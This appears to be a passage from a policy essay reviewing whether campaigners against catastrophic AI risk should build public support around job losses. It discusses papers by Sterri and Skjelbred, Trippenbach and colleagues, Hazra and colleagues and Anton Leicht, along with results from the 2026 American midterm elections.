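2. These workers, and others who expect to join them, become angry.
3. Unions and threatened small businesses turn the anger into a demand for limits on AI, and coordinate across borders.
4. Governments agree to ban frontier research and enforce the ban, which also protects people from extinction.

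The strategy depends on job losses coming quickly. If they came slowly, governments could calm people with small concessions, and workers might blame themselves for not keeping their skills up to date. Sterri and Skjelbred write that workers "need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion". They therefore suggest that, in the short run, people worried about extinction might support faster automation and oppose measures that soften it, such as labour protections, taxes on AI and a universal basic income.

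They admit that this is ethically dubious, but consider it better than letting accidents happen. They argue that societies generally allow firms to replace workers with machines, largely because automation makes almost everyone better off in the long run. That defence doesn't fit their plan well, because the campaigners would want to ban the technology before most of those gains arrived. Opposing a basic income also goes further than letting firms automate, since it would deny unemployed people money that a legislature might otherwise give them.

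Sterri and Skjelbred also acknowledge that mass unemployment could increase the danger. Some skilled people who lost their jobs might use AI to commit atrocities. Voters might turn to authoritarian leaders, who would be less likely to cooperate on a ban, and tension between countries could make nuclear war more likely. A government could try to avoid this by slowing automation, but Sterri and Skjelbred reply that a ban on using AI at work would have weak support and would not stop research, so companies might release far more capable systems all at once when the ban ended. This is a reasonable objection to a workplace ban, but not to unemployment insurance, which doesn't hold back any technology.

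Workers would also be unlikely to trust or follow campaigners who had helped to speed up automation. Some people would therefore have to promote automation while others organised the workers, without the public learning that the two groups were cooperating. Sterri and Skjelbred leave open whether this is possible, and publishing the plan in an academic journal can't have made the cooperation easier to hide.

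Even a successful revolt might come too late, because a laboratory can build a dangerous model long before most firms have adopted an older one. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that investors will pay for better models only if the current ones make money, so rapid automation will probably come before dangerous models. But AI can make a lot of money without causing mass unemployment. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, over 14 times what it had been a year earlier. American unemployment was lower in November 2026 than a year earlier. Governments would also need time to negotiate a ban after the public anger began.

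Sterri and Skjelbred's plan allows for people to become angry because they expect to lose their jobs, and that anger could come much sooner than anger over actual losses. If the earlier anger is enough, though, campaigners have no reason to make anyone poorer first.

### Which messages move people

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) recommends a gentler strategy, which is to start with worries people already have and direct the resulting public pressure towards rules that also cover catastrophic risk.

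They tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to learn which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly.

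Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Children's safety also did well, and the scores of its three messages varied least. Existential risk had the lowest average and came last or second to last in most groups, though it was fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well even though they also involve mass death, perhaps because people find a weapon easier to picture than an AI that escapes control.

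Three messages are a small sample of what could be said on a theme. One message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, pulled down the mental-health average. Without it, people chose mental-health messages as the best about as often as the worst. A better-written warning about extinction might also have scored higher.

The test also compares messages only with one another, so it doesn't show that the winning ones would get anyone to act. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own jobs with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. Sterri and Skjelbred expect this reaction when job losses are gradual, and it would be a serious obstacle to the movement they want.

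The researchers have an interest in their paper's conclusion that the public needs mobilising. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, and another works for Blue State, an agency that runs campaigns. But they write that warnings of mortal danger first brought them to the subject, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to fail.

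People may still be concerned about existential risk despite its low score. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In Seismic's own survey of five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs. The two worries therefore seem about equally common in polls, even if jobs are more likely to move people to act. Campaigners could mention both, since Hoes and Gilardi found little sign in their experiments that reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms.

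Trippenbach and colleagues give an example of how one concern could help with another. Public anger over teenage suicides linked to chatbots might lead to laws requiring safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. Governments could later use the same rules against catastrophic risks. They admit that lawmakers might stop at age limits for chatbots.

It is harder to see how this would work with jobs. When a chatbot harms a child, the obvious question is whether the company tested it properly. But a model that does an accountant's work well enough to replace her has probably passed its tests, and a legislature is more likely to respond by paying for her retraining than by inspecting the model.

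### Protecting work for its own sake

*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) argues that the greatest immediate risk from AI may be the damage to people's agency and economic dignity at work. It doesn't recommend talking about jobs as a way to make people care about something else. It cites a study in which online job posts for writing and coding fell by 21% after ChatGPT appeared, and posts for creating images fell by 17% after image generators arrived.

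Hazra and her co-authors want governments to expand unemployment insurance and retraining, and developers to pay royalties to people whose work trains their models. They also want unions to help make AI policy, so that the largest companies don't write the rules. Under these policies, workers would get much of the help that Sterri and Skjelbred would withhold. Hazra's team sees some logic in slowing AI down but doubts a slowdown would last, because development could move to another country.

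Some safety researchers would object that they should work only on catastrophic risks, where the stakes are highest. The paper argues in response that people judge distant catastrophes badly, and that growing inequality and weaker learning could gradually destabilise society, which is Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulative risk. These arguments support adding the future of work to the field's concerns, but they don't establish that it should come before everything else. Despite its title, the paper calls its position "balanced".

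Some of the recommendations could conflict with efforts to prevent a catastrophe. Hazra and colleagues want AI researchers to concentrate on models with openly published data and weights, in order to weaken the largest companies. Someone worried about misuse might oppose this, since a company can't take back weights it has published. Royalties for novelists wouldn't add to that risk, but they wouldn't help keep AI under control either. This doesn't count against the argument about work, but it does show that a good jobs policy may not make AI safer.

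### Leicht's warnings

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, is the most persistent critic of using jobs in this way. In *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, published early in 2025, he predicted that employment could come to dominate AI policy. People notice when they or their neighbours lose work, and most parties have long experience of promising to protect jobs. When companies announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres and other computing infrastructure, journalists repeatedly asked about employment. Leicht expected safety to get fewer headlines and less time in Congress as a result.

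Leicht also fears bad laws. In *AI & Jobs*, he argued that politicians were eager to act on job losses before anyone had a workable policy to offer them. He expected that, without good ideas from experts, politicians would adapt measures they already favoured, such as tariffs or limits on automation like those in American ports. None of these would require a developer to show that it could control its models.

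The success of a campaign based on jobs would also depend on the economy. Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that once voters connect AI with unemployment, they will blame it for job losses from any cause, and their support for regulation will depend on how they feel about the economy. Over the past year, American unemployment fell while Anthropic's progress sped up, so a campaigner who relied on the unemployment rate would have lost her best evidence just as the case for worrying about powerful AI grew stronger.

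Putting jobs first could also damage a campaigner's reputation for candour. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that Leicht considers expert credibility one of the safety community's greatest assets, and worries that a badly run popular movement would ruin it. If a campaigner has written for years about extinction and suddenly talks only about call-centre jobs, a hostile senator can quote her old essays against her. She can avoid this by admitting which danger worries her most. John Sherman, who runs a campaign group called GuardRail Now, does so when he describes other issues as "side roads" to existential risk. But Sterri and Skjelbred's plan could not work if campaigners were that open.

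Leicht would rather have experts and companies agree on precise safety rules before the public takes much interest. For jobs, where he thinks public attention is inevitable, he would prepare sensible policies and give them to the politicians most likely to need them. He admits some unease about keeping voters out of the discussion, even temporarily. He also accepts that popular anger can block a bad law, as it did when a very mixed coalition defeated attempts to stop American states from regulating AI. If companies refuse every compromise, he thinks it is rational for their opponents to turn to the public.

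Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will act on AI with or without the safety community, and that the groups that turn up will shape the result. People worried about extinction are not yet a large group. In March 2026, a protest outside Anthropic's office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. McCoy expects much bigger crowds over jobs, children and surveillance. He may be right, but those larger groups would then largely decide what the movement asked for.

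### The 2026 midterms

These ideas had their first large test in the American elections of November 2026. Candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm WilmerHale for its clients. Democrats won large majorities in both houses of Congress.

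It is unclear from the polls how much AI had to do with that. Hashim and colleagues report that fewer than 0.5% of voters in a New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centres as the most important issue in their vote. But in an NBC exit poll cited in Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026), 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. These results are compatible, because voters can consider many issues major but name only one as the most important. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so some of the 56% may have been thinking mainly about their electricity bills.

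Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI did not decide many votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. The results of campaign spending are also hard to interpret. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by AI campaign groups lost, but a great many Republicans lost that night. Groups that favour safety rules or oppose big technology companies also outspent the industry's groups, by $44.4 million to $27.9 million in Gage's count.

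The clearest results came from local votes on data centres, where the industry lost 40 of 41. Democrats in more than 130 federal and state governors' races had run advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). People were angry enough to vote against AI while unemployment was around 4%, which counts against Sterri and Skjelbred's view that workers must suffer first. It also suggests that public anger may come soon enough.

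But the anger mostly led to measures about data-centre construction. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. A shortage of computing power on that scale might slow the training of larger models, so these measures could reduce catastrophic risk by accident. Companies could also respond by building elsewhere, or by giving their own research priority on the capacity they have. Refusing a data centre gives a town no control over which models the company trains at other sites.

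### Jobs and extinction in the same campaign

Senator Bernie Sanders has tried to raise both dangers together. In February 2026 he met Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at the institute's offices in Berkeley. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez later proposed a moratorium. Transformer describes Sanders as a natural ally because he has spent his career opposing unaccountable billionaires, and preventing superintelligence would mean opposing some of them.

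Leicht thinks the safety advocates who encouraged the proposal made a mistake. He calls it incoherent and says even its would-be supporters defend it only as a way to "send a message". In his view, Sanders's wing of the party would have turned against AI anyway, because doing so fits its general case against corporations. He argues that the advocates sped this up and added some language about safety, but now depend on how voters feel about democratic socialism. He thinks they should have first worked out what a socialist could usefully propose on AI, workers and redistribution.

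This is a fair criticism of the proposal, but it doesn't show that mentioning jobs and extinction together puts voters off. Leicht also thought such policies had almost no chance of passing. After the midterms, Hashim thought that moratoria on data centres and strict liability for developers might be possible. Leicht concedes that someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely might reasonably accept an unpredictable campaign, since a predictable one wouldn't change the odds.

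### Whether any law has followed

Attention to jobs has not yet clearly led to an American law on catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address such risks, but both date from 2025, before the midterm campaign, and neither is mainly about employment. Supporters of an earlier California bill, SB 1047, sought help from SAG-AFTRA, a performers' union whose members AI could replace. Newsom vetoed the bill, but that is weak evidence against working with unions, especially since SB 53 followed a year later.

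Public support for AI safety rules does not seem to depend on job losses. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. This broad support may still be too weak to change many votes, a problem that campaigning on jobs is meant to solve.

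The new Congress will be a better test. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most advanced AI, had not become law by the midterms. Hashim expects a stronger bill to pass in the first few months of 2027, with compulsory testing and government approval for the most powerful models, though President Trump would still have to sign it. But Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, argue that voters will judge the Democrats in 2028 by whether their AI policies have changed daily life, and a rule about testing unreleased models would change it very little.

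If a strong safety law passes, it will be hard to tell how much the jobs campaign contributed, because lawmakers also have a surge of AI-assisted cyberattacks to worry about. WilmerHale expects them to question companies about how they test and monitor their models. The votes of members who campaigned mainly on job losses would help show the campaign's effect. If those members supply the majority for compulsory testing, Trippenbach and colleagues will have an example of concern about one harm helping to prevent another. If they instead spend 2027 on electricity prices and retraining grants, Leicht's prediction will have been more accurate.
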